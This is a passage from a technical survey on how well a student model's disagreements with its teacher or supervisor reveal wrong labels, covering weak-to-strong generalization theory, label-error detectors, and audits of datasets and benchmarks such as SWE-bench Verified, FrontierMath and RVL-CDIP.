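The last average cannot be negative. By the second and third conditions, the student could have moved its predictions a little way from S towards Y. If the last average were negative, a small enough move would have brought the predictions closer to the teacher's labels, so S would not have been the best fit. Leaving out the last term gives the inequality.

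If the student can only approximately represent the truth, or trains on a limited number of labels, the bound gains error terms, which can be large. On one of the paper's molecular datasets, the teacher's error minus the misfit was −0.89, while the student's actual error was 1.39.

The third condition determines whether the disagreement counts against the labels or the student. Charikar and colleagues swapped the models in a simulation, so that the one with the better representation supplied the labels. The misfit then matched the amount by which the student was *worse* than its teacher. The same thing happened without a swap when they cut the pretraining data from ten tasks of 2,000 examples to five tasks of 250, because the eight-layer student learned a poorer representation than its two-layer teacher. The bigger model is therefore not always the stronger one, and the misfit alone does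 not show which model is stronger.

Labels for factual statements are categories, which the original theorem does not cover. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to classification, with the gain measured in cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. The student must combine many simple classifiers and minimise a reversed form of the usual loss, so the guarantee, which covers loss but not accuracy, does not apply to ordinary fine-tuning. Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested the method on four text datasets, with the smallest GPT-2 model teaching three larger ones. Every student had a lower loss than its teacher, and larger students had both a larger misfit and a lower loss. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, whereas under the theorem the gain should be at least as large as the misfit,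 apart from an error term. They attribute this mainly to the theorem's assumption that the student can represent the truth, because even students trained on correct labels kept a noticeable loss.

Without such conditions, disagreement does not favour the student or the teacher. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, showed that in classification the student's loss can be higher or lower than the teacher's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. The student can therefore be much better or much worse than the teacher only if the two disagree a lot, and ordinary training pushes the student to agree.

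### Why an average gain does not identify the wrong labels

Both sides of the inequality are averages over all examples, so it can hold even when individual disagreements wrongly suggest label errors. For example, a student whose representation does not distinguish between four true statements about vitamins must give all four the same score, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The teacher labels one statement 1 and the other three 0.

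The best fit to these labels is their average, 0.25. The teacher's error is 0.75, the misfit is 0.19 and the student's error is 0.56. The theorem's conditions all hold, so the student's gain is exactly the misfit. But the student disagrees most with the first label, by 0.75, which is the only correct one. It differs from each of the three wrong labels by only 0.25. If scores below 0.5 count as "false", the student also rejects all four statements, so its accuracy is 0% compared with the teacher's 25%, even though its squared error is lower. If the teacher had rejected only one of the four, the student would have disagreed most with the wrong label.

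*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) helps show which errors a student can be expected to correct. It drops the conditions that the student's functions form a convex set and include the truth, and it averages over the randomness of training, treating the teacher as one of many that could have arisen. The student's gain is then at least the expected misfit minus a residual, which is zero when the student's predictions equal the average predictions of all the teachers that could have produced that student. Averaging cancels mistakes that differ from teacher to teacher but keeps a mistake that all of them make, so a student that matches the average repeats that mistake and does not disagree with the label.

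A student can also improve for reasons that have little to do with individual labels. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed simple models and found three mechanisms. In the first, the teacher has fitted its training data too closely, and the student corrects for this with stronger regularisation, a penalty on extreme parameter values. In the second, the student's penalty suits the true function better than the teacher's does. These two mechanisms can shift many predictions slightly, which lowers the average error but gives little reason to suspect any particular label. In the third, the student learns easy features of the task from the teacher and uses its pretraining for hard features that the teacher cannot capture. This mechanism is the most likely to produce the confident, specific disagreements that a label check needs.

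Even a guarantee that the student is more accurate than its supervisor would not identify which of their disagreements are supervisor errors. If a supervisor errs on 10% of yes/no labels and a student on 5%, the precision of disagreement as a sign of supervisor error can be anywhere from 67% to 100%, and its recall from 50% to 100%, depending on how many errors the two share.

### Pseudolabel correction

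*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) comes closer to individual labels. Its theorem explains how a student can correct some of the teacher's labels, which the paper calls pseudolabels. The theorem relies on neighbours, which are examples that a sensible student should treat alike, such as a review and its paraphrase. Suppose a wrongly labelled review has many correctly labelled paraphrases. A student that gives them all the same answer can match the wrong label only by contradicting the correct ones. Matching the correct labels means fewer disagreements with the teacher overall, so training favours the correct answer.

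The theorem treats each true class separately and assumes that the teacher mislabels fewer than half of its members. It also requires the student to give the same answer to most examples and their neighbours, and to fit the teacher's labels reasonably well. The other main assumption, expansion, concerns how densely neighbours link the correctly labelled examples to the wrongly labelled ones. With an expansion of 1, any large enough set that the theorem considers, say half of the correctly labelled examples, must have neighbours among at least the same share of the wrongly labelled ones. If a is the teacher's error rate and c the expansion, the bound is

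student's error ≤ disagreement with the teacher + a(1 − 1.5c) + a penalty for inconsistent answers

For a perfectly consistent student, this guarantees an improvement when the disagreement is smaller than 1.5ca. More disagreement weakens this guarantee, whereas in the theorem of Charikar and colleagues disagreement measures the gain. The two results are compatible, because a student that corrected every error and changed nothing else would disagree with its teacher at exactly the rate a. If the student disagrees more often than that, some of the disagreements must be its own mistakes.

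Errors that cover a whole topic break the expansion assumption. If the teacher rejects every claim about vitamins, the paraphrases of a mislabelled claim are mislabelled too, so the student has no correctly labelled neighbours to learn the right answer from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) links expansion to examples that contain both an easy pattern, which the weak teacher can use, and a hard one that only the strong student can learn. If that is right, correction depends on the dataset as well as the student.

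Lang and colleagues tested the theorem on film reviews. Their teacher was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and gave no label when the counts were equal. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained language model's representation. They used paraphrases as neighbours and estimated the expansion with a heuristic search that may miss the worst case. The student's error rates are the worst of five training runs.

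| True class | Teacher's error | Expansion | Disagreement | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 11% | 0.85 | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive reviews | 33% | 0.50 | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The bound correctly separated the class in which the student corrected its teacher from the one in which it did not. Because the labels are binary, the figures also give a rough estimate of the share of disagreements that were label errors, assuming that the worst disagreement and the worst error came from the same run. That share was about 79% for negative reviews and about 47%, just below break-even, for positive reviews.

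Someone checking the labels would see only the label and the student's answer, not the true class. If the two classes were equally large, the label was wrong in about 84% of the cases where it was "negative" and the student answered "positive", but in only about 38% of the cases where it was "positive" and the student answered "negative". Flipping only the "negative" labels that the student contradicted would then have left fewer errors than flipping every label it contradicted.

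## Experiments in which the wrong labels are known

Lang and colleagues could count how many disagreements were label errors because they knew the correct sentiment of every film review. Most experiments on finding label errors also rely on knowing the correct labels. Researchers take a dataset whose labels they trust, replace some with wrong ones and record which. They can then compute a detector's exact precision and recall. On an ordinary dataset, researchers can estimate precision by checking only the flagged labels. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, point out that measuring recall would mean checking every label, which usually costs too much.

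The simplest way to plant errors is uniform noise, which replaces a label with any other class at random. Asymmetric noise changes a label to one particular class, for example from "truck" to "automobile". Some researchers instead collect new labels from people for a dataset that already has trusted ones, and count every difference as an error. CIFAR-10N does this with three new labels for each training photograph in CIFAR-10. Taking the majority label gives 9% errors. A version known as "worst", which uses a wrong label whenever at least one of the three is wrong, has 40% errors.

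Some of the trusted labels are wrong too, and when a detector flags one, it counts as a false alarm. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, planted errors in 10% of the labels of CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Confident learning reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.50. On a set of test images that excluded the errors people had already verified, it reached 0.58.

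### Why timing matters

Many detectors depend on the tendency of networks to learn shared patterns before memorising individual examples, which *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) reported. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs of birds, 800 labelled correctly and 200 with wrong labels spread evenly over nine other classes, about 22 each. Early in training, the network treats the birds much alike. The 800 "bird" labels outweigh the 22 "dog" labels, so the network predicts "bird" even for a bird labelled "dog". Once it has fitted the 800 correct labels, they produce little loss. Most of the remaining weight updates then come from the 200 wrong labels, which the network memorises image by image. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) gives the same account of these two phases.

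Language models can go through the same phases. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained models on addition problems, some with wrong answers. For example, the training data gave the sum of 3012 and 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. By step 4,000 the models answered nearly all of the wrongly labelled problems correctly, although they had never seen the correct answers. By the end of training they gave the wrong answers from the data but still solved new problems.

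Models do not always learn right labels before wrong ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that models learned wrong answers to arithmetic problems faster than right ones when every update used the whole dataset. The explanation resembles the Mercury example, in which a wrong label pushed the model harder than a right one. The finding may not carry over to ordinary training, which uses small random batches, but we can't assume that a loss recorded early in training is a reliable guide to which labels are wrong.

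Test accuracy isn't a reliable sign of when memorisation starts either. According to *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026), large image networks reached their best test accuracy after fitting all their training labels, including the wrong ones. Someone who keeps the model with the best test accuracy may therefore keep one that no longer contradicts any of those labels.

There is also less time to find human labelling errors than random ones before a network memorises them. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), which introduced CIFAR-10N, found that networks memorised human errors more easily than artificial ones at the same error rate. The paper's explanation is that people tend to mislabel misleading or ambiguous images. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models memorised fewer wrong labels when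 only a small number of parameters were trained than under full fine-tuning.

### The margin averaged over training

A detector can use the whole course of training instead of one moment. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) records each example's margin after every epoch, or pass over the data. The margin is the network's raw score for the given label minus its highest score for any other class. The area under the margin is the average of these values. For example, a bird labelled "dog" might have margins of −3, −0.5 and +4 in three successive epochs, as the network gradually memorises the label. The average is −1.75 after two epochs, which suggests a wrong label, but +0.17 after three, which no longer does. Pleiss and colleagues therefore stop before the first scheduled drop in the learning rate, because networks memorise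 most after it.

The method also needs a cut-off between suspicious and acceptable averages. Pleiss and colleagues set one by adding a fake class and moving a random share of the examples into it. All of these labels are wrong, so the network can learn them only by memorising. The method flags any remaining example whose average is at or below the 99th percentile of the averages in the fake class. A second run moves a different random share, so that the method can also check the examples moved in the first. The two runs are shortened and together take about as much computation as one normal training run.

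With uniform noise, precision and recall were at least 90% when a large share of the labels was wrong, but lower on CIFAR-100 when errors were rarer. On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, retraining without the flagged images cut the test error from 25.0% to 9.8%, compared with 9.0% for a network trained only on the correctly labelled images. On CIFAR-100 with the same share of errors, the cleaned data gave a lower error than the correctly labelled images alone, 34.5% against 35.5%. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that their method also removed ambiguous images from the original dataset. On CIFAR-100 without planted errors, it removed 13% of the images and lowered the error from 33.0% to 31.8%. A gain in accuracy therefore does not prove that the removed labels were wrong.

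Systematic errors are harder for this method to find. When Pleiss and colleagues gave 40% of each class the label of one neighbouring class, recall dropped sharply. If 40% of all birds have the label "dog", the network learns to give "dog" a probability of about 0.4 for any bird. The mislabelled birds then have higher margins than the examples in the fake class, so they are above the cut-off and are not flagged. Cleaning lowered the test error on CIFAR-10 only from 43.7% to 41.3%, while the best competing method reached 16.0%.

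### Finding errors after the model has memorised them

Averaging the margin requires records from training, which people who receive a finished model often don't have. Li and colleagues propose a gradient test for that situation, which they call a label-swap test. They describe their paper as a preliminary version.

The gradient of an example lists how much each parameter would have to change to lower the loss on that example. In the layers that the test uses, the gradient for each weight is the product of two signals, summed over the parts of the image. One is the activation entering the layer, which reflects what the image shows. The other is the error returning from the output, which depends on the label. Fitting the label shrinks the error towards zero, and with it the gradient, the loss and every detector that relies on their size. The pattern of the gradient across the weights survives.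 The test proceeds as follows:

1. It takes the absolute gradient values in the last four blocks of the network and divides them by their sum. Li and colleagues call the result the gradient allocation.
2. It averages the allocations of all examples that have the same given label, leaving out the example under test.
3. It finds the other class whose average is most similar to the example's allocation.
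4. It gives the example that class as its label, recomputes the allocation, and flags the example if the new label fits better than the old one.

An example's fit is its similarity to the average of its labelled class minus its highest similarity to any other class. Suppose a cat labelled "dog" has a similarity of 0.70 to the dogs and 0.75 to the cats, which gives a fit of −0.05. With the label "cat", its similarity is 0.90 to the cats and 0.72 to the dogs, which gives a fit of 0.18. The test flags the original label and proposes "cat". It doesn't need a cut-off, correct labels or further training.

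Li and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained image networks, ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T, for 40 epochs and then tested 5,000 training images. They report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the "worst" version of CIFAR-10N, the loss for ViT-S had an AUC of 0.98 after two epochs but only 0.76 after 40. The label-swap test still had an AUC of 0.97 after 40 epochs and flagged 72% of the errors.

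The 72% figure depends on the kind of error. With uniform noise, the test found about 94% of the errors on the same network. It found 51% of the errors that remained after the majority vote in CIFAR-10N, 45% of those in CIFAR-100 with human labels, and 24% of those in a smaller dataset in which each image had one random annotator's label and 5% of the labels were wrong. Precision was between 89% and 96% on these three datasets. In the smallest, 62% of the wrong labels were on images that people also found hard, meaning that fewer than 90% of annotators chose the true class. The test found at most 18% of the errors on those images, compared with 39% on the others.

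Results were weakest on text. Li and colleagues tested three language models that had fitted human labels for news articles, where 37% of the labels were wrong. The test flagged between 1% and 6% of the labels, so it missed at least five out of six errors. Its average AUC across nine text settings was 0.72, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 for the loss and the other signals from the finished model, but this was far below the results on images.

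Li and colleagues also removed the flagged images and retrained. The table gives the test accuracy of ViT-S in per cent. Removal by loss took out the same number of images as the label-swap test had flagged, but chose those with the highest loss in the finished model.

| Labels | Share wrong | No removal | Random removal | By loss | Label-swap test | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
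| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 9% | 94.6 | 94.7 | 96.0 | 96.3 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR-10N, "worst" | 40% | 72.1 | 73.0 | 81.0 | 89.1 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform noise | 60% | 48.1 | 49.9 | 75.5 | 94.7 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-100N | 40% | 68.9 | 68.9 | 73.0 | 75.7 | 78.9 |

Removing random images changed little, so the gains came from the test's choice of images. The same network reached 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 90.8% on CIFAR-100 when all the labels were correct. Cleaning therefore recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost with the "worst" labels and less than a third on CIFAR-100N.

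Confident learning separated right from wrong labels about as well as the label-swap test but took about 100 times the computation. Its AUC averaged 0.97 over 11 settings, against 0.96 for the label-swap test, and the difference was not statistically significant. A smaller share of the labels it flagged were wrong (85% against 94%), but with human labels it found more of the errors, including 70% of those in CIFAR-100N. That explains why it gained more from retraining in every human-label row of the table, even though it also removed more correct labels.

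The gap was larger with asymmetric noise, which is closer to the errors of a supervisor who confuses two similar classes. When Li and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in each CIFAR-100 class to a similar class, 95% of the examples that the label-swap test flagged were mislabeled, compared with 56% for confident learning. Recall was almost the same, at 64% for the label-swap test and 67% for confident learning.

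Anyone who can keep a copy of the model from early in training needs neither method. On the "worst" labels, the plain loss after two epochs had an AUC of 0.98, against 0.97 for the label-swap test on the finished model. Saving the copy takes almost no extra work, and computing the loss takes one pass over the data.

### Random errors and the errors people make

Chong and colleagues tested whether detectors that work on random label errors also work on human ones. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a pretrained language model from Microsoft, on one part of a text dataset and ranked the examples in another part by their loss. In a variant, they averaged the predictions of three fine-tuned models before computing the loss.

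To get known errors, Chong and colleagues used datasets that people had labelled more than once. In one, 17 experts had marked the part of speech of every word in 1,827 tweets, and crowd workers had later done the same. Chong and colleagues made one version by replacing 5% of the final labels with answers from annotators who had disagreed with them. In another, they used the crowd's majority answer for every word, which differed from the experts' in 20% of cases. They also planted dissenting answers in SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

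Random errors had much higher losses than correct labels, but the losses on human errors were spread out and overlapped with those on correct labels. The table assumes that someone checks the labels with the highest loss under the three-model variant. If they check as many labels as there are errors, precision and recall are equal.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Errors found by checking as many labels as there are errors | Errors found by checking twice as many | The same number of random checks |
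|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, dissenting answers | 5% | 66% | 88% | 10% |
| SNLI, dissenting answers | 5% | 46% | 68% | 10% |
| Tweets, crowd majority | 20% | 48% | 65% | 41% |

Ranking words by loss saves a lot of checking when an error arises because one annotator departs from the others. In the first dataset, checking the tenth of the words with the highest loss finds most of the errors. When the majority is wrong, checking two fifths of the words finds about two thirds of the errors, only one and a half times as many as random checks would. The model had learned the crowd's errors from the training labels and repeated them on the words it checked. Its accuracy was 89.3% against the crowd's labels but 82.0% against the experts'.

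Correcting the most suspicious labels in the validation and test data lowered measured accuracy only from 89.3% to 88.5%, still more than six points above the true accuracy. In the version with 5% dissenting answers, the same correction moved measured accuracy to 92.9%, almost exactly the true 93.0%.

The choice of scoring rule made little difference, so most of the benefit came from the pretrained model. Adding confident learning to the three-model variant barely changed the results. Across 13 language models, those with a lower loss on the task were much better at finding errors, so a stronger model should be better at finding scattered mistakes. Chong and colleagues tested models up to 2022, and later ones are far stronger. But training a model on the crowd's own labels would not help it find mistakes the crowd shares, even if the training made it stronger.

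### Hard examples and wrong labels

Detectors that rely on loss or probability confuse wrong labels with correct labels on unusual examples, a problem that Brodley and Friedl left open. Pellegrino and colleagues measured this effect by running one detector, confident learning, on datasets of different difficulty. With 10% planted errors and ordinary training, it reached an F1 score of 0.97 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 0.50 on CIFAR-100.

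The arithmetic in the previous section accounts for most of the difference between MNIST and CIFAR-100. Trained on the original labels, the networks reached over 99% accuracy on MNIST and 74.5% on CIFAR-100. Among 10,000 labels with 1,000 planted errors, a network that errs on 1% of images contradicts about 90 correct labels, while one that errs on 25.5% contradicts about 2,300. Even if both networks contradict every wrong label, flagging all disagreements gives a precision of 92% on MNIST and 30% on CIFAR-100, which corresponds to F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.47.

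Pellegrino and colleagues tried to improve detection with a piecewise-zero loss, which ignores any example whose given label has a probability below a small cut-off, after one epoch of ordinary training. With 40% errors on CIFAR-10, it raised F1 from 0.77 to 0.91. With 10% errors on CIFAR-100, F1 rose only from 0.50 to 0.51, probably because most of the examples it ignored were hard ones with correct labels. The gains may also be overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-off that scored best against the planted errors, which is impossible when the errors are unknown, and ran competing methods only with their published settings.

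Tracking a model's predictions for an example throughout training separates mislabelled examples from hard, correctly labelled ones better than a single probability does. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) compares two photographs of harmless moles, one wrongly labelled as melanoma and one labelled correctly but hard to classify. The entropy of the predictions, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability, did not distinguish them. Across the dataset, however, predictions for mislabelled images usually contradicted the label throughout training, while predictions for hard images with correct labels matched it in some epochs and not in others. In Pellegrino and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100 with 10% of the labels wrong, the area under the margin reached an F1 of 0.75, compared with 0.50 for confident learning, although the networks and the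 length of training also differed.

Hard examples can harm training even when their labels are right. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) studied preference data, in which a label records which of two answers people preferred. Training on the hardest examples lowered performance, so the researchers flipped the labels of the 40% with the highest loss, in case these were errors, but performance did not recover. Under the break-even rule, nearly half of those labels could still be wrong, but the experiment shows that a high loss was not enough reason to reverse a label.

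### What planted errors leave out

An experimenter plants errors without regard to what the checking model believes, so the model shares almost none of them at the start and can come to share them only by learning them from the labels. A real supervisor's mistakes may already be in the model's pretraining data, and high recall on planted errors doesn't show how many of those mistakes the model shares. The closest test so far uses the crowd-majority version of the tweets, where the errors are the supervisor's own, and there the detector did little better than random checks.

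Planted errors are also much more common than real ones. Many of the experiments corrupt between 20% and 60% of the labels, while Chong and colleagues cite estimates that 1–5% of labels in common language datasets are wrong. Li and colleagues found 72% of human errors when 40% of the labels were wrong, but 51% when 9% were. Part of the fall probably comes from the majority vote, which removes easy mistakes and leaves those on misleading images. A careful supervisor's labels are likely to contain the same kind of hard mistakes.

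A dataset with planted errors needs an answer key, and if the questions are too hard for the supervisor, someone more competent has to write it. Researchers can also test a detector on the supervisor's own mistakes by having experts answer a random sample of the questions and treating the supervisor's wrong answers in that sample as the known errors. The sample has to be large. If the supervisor errs on 5% of questions, a sample of 500 will contain about 25 errors. A detector that finds 15 of them has a measured recall of 60%, plus or minus about 19 percentage points.

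## Audits in which people checked the disputed labels

Real datasets don't come with a list of their errors, so people have to check the labels. Most audits check only the labels that a model disagrees with. This measures precision but gives only a lower bound on the number of errors. If 300 of 400 flagged labels in a dataset of 10,000 are wrong, the 9,600 unchecked labels could contain another 100 errors or another 2,000, so recall could be 75% or 13%.

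Reviewing every label, or a random sample, would narrow the range of possible error rates, but some researchers assume a rate instead. Chong and colleagues had crowd workers check the labels that their detectors ranked as most likely to be wrong in two collections of film and product reviews. Checking all 25,000 labels in each would have cost too much, so they estimated recall by assuming that 5% of the labels were wrong. If 10% were wrong, their recall estimates are twice as high as they should be.

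### Checking only the contradictions

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues studied four datasets whose labels record whether one text is factually consistent with another. MNBM pairs news articles with machine-written summaries, BEGIN pairs source passages with chatbot replies, VitaminC pairs Wikipedia sentences with claims, and PAWS pairs sentences with possible paraphrases. In MNBM, for example, annotators had accepted a summary in which police stop a 15-year-old for driving a taxi, although in the article he was driving a tractor.

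The researchers gave 160 examples from each dataset to four language models, using four differently worded prompts per model and no training on the data. Their main results combine two of the models, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. They averaged each answer's probability over the eight outputs, predicted the more probable answer and used its average probability as the confidence.

Two of the authors then labelled the examples on which the models contradicted the original label. They worked separately, with the examples in random order and the original label and the models' answer hidden, before discussing the cases on which they differed. All other examples kept their original labels. The precision of a disagreement is the fraction of contradicted labels that were wrong. It equals the share of all labels found to be wrong divided by the share that the models contradicted.

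| Dataset | Labels the models contradicted | Labels found wrong | Precision of a disagreement | Lower bound for the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC (claims) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% | 4.4% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% | 3.0% |

In total, the models contradicted about 182 of the 640 labels, and about 84 of those 182 were wrong, a precision of 46%. Flipping all 182 would have corrected 84 labels and made 98 correct ones wrong. Precision was above 50% only in BEGIN, so in the other three datasets the models made more mistakes than the annotators, at least among the labels the review could judge. The models date from 2023, and current ones would probably do better. The true precision may be slightly lower than 46%, because the paper's table of expert agreement covers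 222 examples, 40 more than the percentages imply. Some of the 84 wrong labels may be among those 40, which the models did not contradict.

The lower bounds in the last column are the lower ends of 95% confidence intervals, adjusted for the size of the full dataset, so they allow for the small samples. They don't allow for errors that the models share with the annotators, which this review could not find. The true error rate could therefore be well above even the sample figure.

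Precision depended heavily on the models' confidence. Nahum and colleagues sorted the contradictions by confidence into groups of roughly equal size. When confidence was above 95%, over two thirds of the contradicted labels were wrong, so flipping them would correct at least two labels for each one it made wrong. At low confidence, the experts often sided with the original label. Each group has only about 40 examples, so the two-thirds figure has a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points either way. Detection also improved with more models and prompts.

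The result of an audit also depends on who does the checking. Nahum and colleagues paid crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label 400 of the same examples, with three workers per example. The researchers rejected about half of the submitted work, mostly because the explanations were missing, copied or contradictory. Even in the work they accepted, the agreement score was 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Workers tended to overlook inconsistencies. Of the examples that all three called consistent, 38% were inconsistent according to both the original label and the corrected one. An audit that relied on similar workers would have given little reliable evidence about which labels were wrong. The researchers note that workers with special training, which these lacked, might do better.

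Nahum and colleagues also tested removing or flipping flagged labels without checking them first. They fine-tuned two versions of DeBERTa, one already trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on up to 840 further examples from each dataset. Before training, they either removed the examples whose labels the flagging models contradicted with confidence above a chosen threshold, or flipped those labels. As a control, they removed or flipped the same number of examples at random. At high thresholds, both treatments improved AUC for telling consistent texts from inconsistent ones by up to 4% over training on the original labels. The random controls brought no such gain.

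Flipping labels worked better than removing them when confidence was high. That fits the precision of over two thirds on the test examples, which is above break-even. But nobody checked the flipped training labels, so their precision is unknown. All four datasets had high error rates. If errors were rarer, a larger share of the labels flipped at the same threshold would have been correct before the flip.

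Correcting the test labels changed the ranking of nine models. GPT-4 rose from third place to first, as its AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.93, while the standard version of DeBERTa fell from second to eighth. DeBERTa had learned the annotators' habits from the training data. Where the original test label was wrong, the correct answer was "consistent" in 58% of cases, but DeBERTa gave that answer in only 36%, about as often as it did elsewhere. The size of GPT-4's gain should be treated with some caution, because the review changed a label only where the combined models had contradicted it, so the combined models' score could only rise. Any mistake they shared with the annotators still counts as a correct answer.

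### Benchmarks that strong models kept failing

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, used the same design but a looser criterion for which labels to check. They gave samples from 15 older benchmarks to several frontier models and checked by hand every question where at least one model disagreed with the label. They corrected wrong labels, removed badly written questions and called the cleaned versions "platinum" benchmarks.

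Excluding the one benchmark with images, the samples contained 3,062 questions. The researchers found 26 with a wrong answer and 310 that they judged too badly written to keep. In one arithmetic problem, the number of cattle stalls changes from ten to twenty halfway through, and a mathematics question asks about a curve without giving its equations. Replacing the answer does not fix a flawed question, so most of the disagreements that exposed a fault called for removing the question.

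The share of model failures caused by flaws in the benchmark varied widely. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, cleaning the benchmark cut the average number of errors per model from 18.8 to 4.3, so about 77% of the apparent failures came from the benchmark. The share was 5% for high-school mathematics questions from MMLU and zero for two logic benchmarks. Vendrow and colleagues think the rate was low for the logic benchmarks because a computer program generated them.

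Agreement among several models does not prove the label wrong either. In a benchmark that tests whether models can tell what a pronoun refers to, only 10% of model failures came from faulty questions. In one question, somebody stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea "because it got full of ink". "It" refers to the coffee, but most of the models chose the pen.

Vendrow and colleagues describe their counts as lower bounds, because their method misses an ambiguous question if every model reads it the way its author did. A small check suggests that they missed little on the MMLU questions. In a separate project, human experts had reviewed every answer for 100 of these questions. The two reviews agreed on all but one, where an expert had replaced a right answer with a wrong one. But Vendrow and colleagues had found only two bad questions among the 270 in their MMLU sample, so there were few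 errors for either review to miss.

Coding benchmarks use hidden tests instead of labels to check a model's change to a program, so a test that rejects a correct solution works like a wrong label. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem. They found flawed tests in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

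According to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026), 35.5% of the audited problems had tests that required specific function names the task description never mentioned, so a working solution that used a different but reasonable name would fail. Another 18.8% had tests that checked for unrelated features.

The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark. The full share is at least that high, since the audit left out the 362 problems that o3 could solve. Tests that are too lenient would be hard to find this way, because a model passes them. The three expert reviews of 2024 had not prevented the flaws, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but its later audit of that benchmark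 also found many flawed tasks.

The same institute's FrontierMath benchmark gives a rough idea of how much an AI screen can miss. Mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems, which can take researchers hours or days to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. After a human review, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported errors in 42% of problems.

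The reference site systems-analysis.ru lists 135 corrected and 12 removed problems among the original 350, a total of 147. If the May figure of a third, or about 117 problems, covers everything the AI screen flagged, the screen found at most about 80% of the errors that Epoch AI eventually addressed, even if every flag was valid.

### A review of all 400,000 labels

Stefan Larson and Kevin Leach organised a review of every label in the RVL-CDIP dataset, which they describe in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*. The dataset contains 400,000 scanned pages from American tobacco company files that litigation made public. The pages fall into 16 categories of about equal size, such as letter, memo and invoice. The dataset's creators never published definitions of the categories, so Larson and Leach read 1,000 pages from each and wrote their own.

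Seven undergraduate volunteers then spent about two years comparing every page with the criteria for its given category and answering "yes", "no" or "unsure". The project lead rechecked every "no" and "unsure" but only a sample of the "yes" answers. In a test on 1,500 pages, the agreement score was 0.74. Unlike the experts in the study of factual consistency, the volunteers knew the given label. This may have made them more likely to accept it, so even this review may have missed some errors.

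The full review found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, with rates ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31% for letters. The same group had earlier estimated an error rate of 9.8% from a random sample of 16,000 training pages, a twentieth of the training data. The full review found 10.5% for the training data. A random sample gives the error rate almost as well as a complete review and takes much less work, but it doesn't show which of the remaining labels are wrong.

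Because the review covered every label, Larson and Leach could measure the recall of confident learning on real errors. They trained eleven classifiers, three times each, on the 320,000 training pages and ran the method on the 40,000 test pages. The review had found 4,317 wrong labels among the test pages and left 402 undecided. Larson and Leach counted both groups as wrong, for a total of 4,719 (11.8%). The table shows five of the eleven classifiers.

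| Classifier | Test accuracy on the given labels | Estimated share of wrong labels | Labels flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (image) | 89.3% | 4.5% | 5.3% | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| VGG-16 (image) | 91.3% | 6.0% | 6.3% | 42.6% | 22.8% |
| BERT (text) | 92.3% | 5.3% | 5.6% | 47.6% | 22.5% |
| LayoutLM (text and layout) | 93.4% | 4.5% | 4.7% | 52.1% | 20.6% |
| LayoutLMv3 (image, text and layout) | 94.8% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 57.1% | 10.5% |

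Across the eleven classifiers, confident learning estimated that between 2.0% and 6.0% of the labels were wrong, which was two to six times too low. It found between 10.5% and 22.8% of the wrong labels. Its precision was between 39.7% and 57.1%, similar to that in the study by Nahum and colleagues, who could not measure recall.

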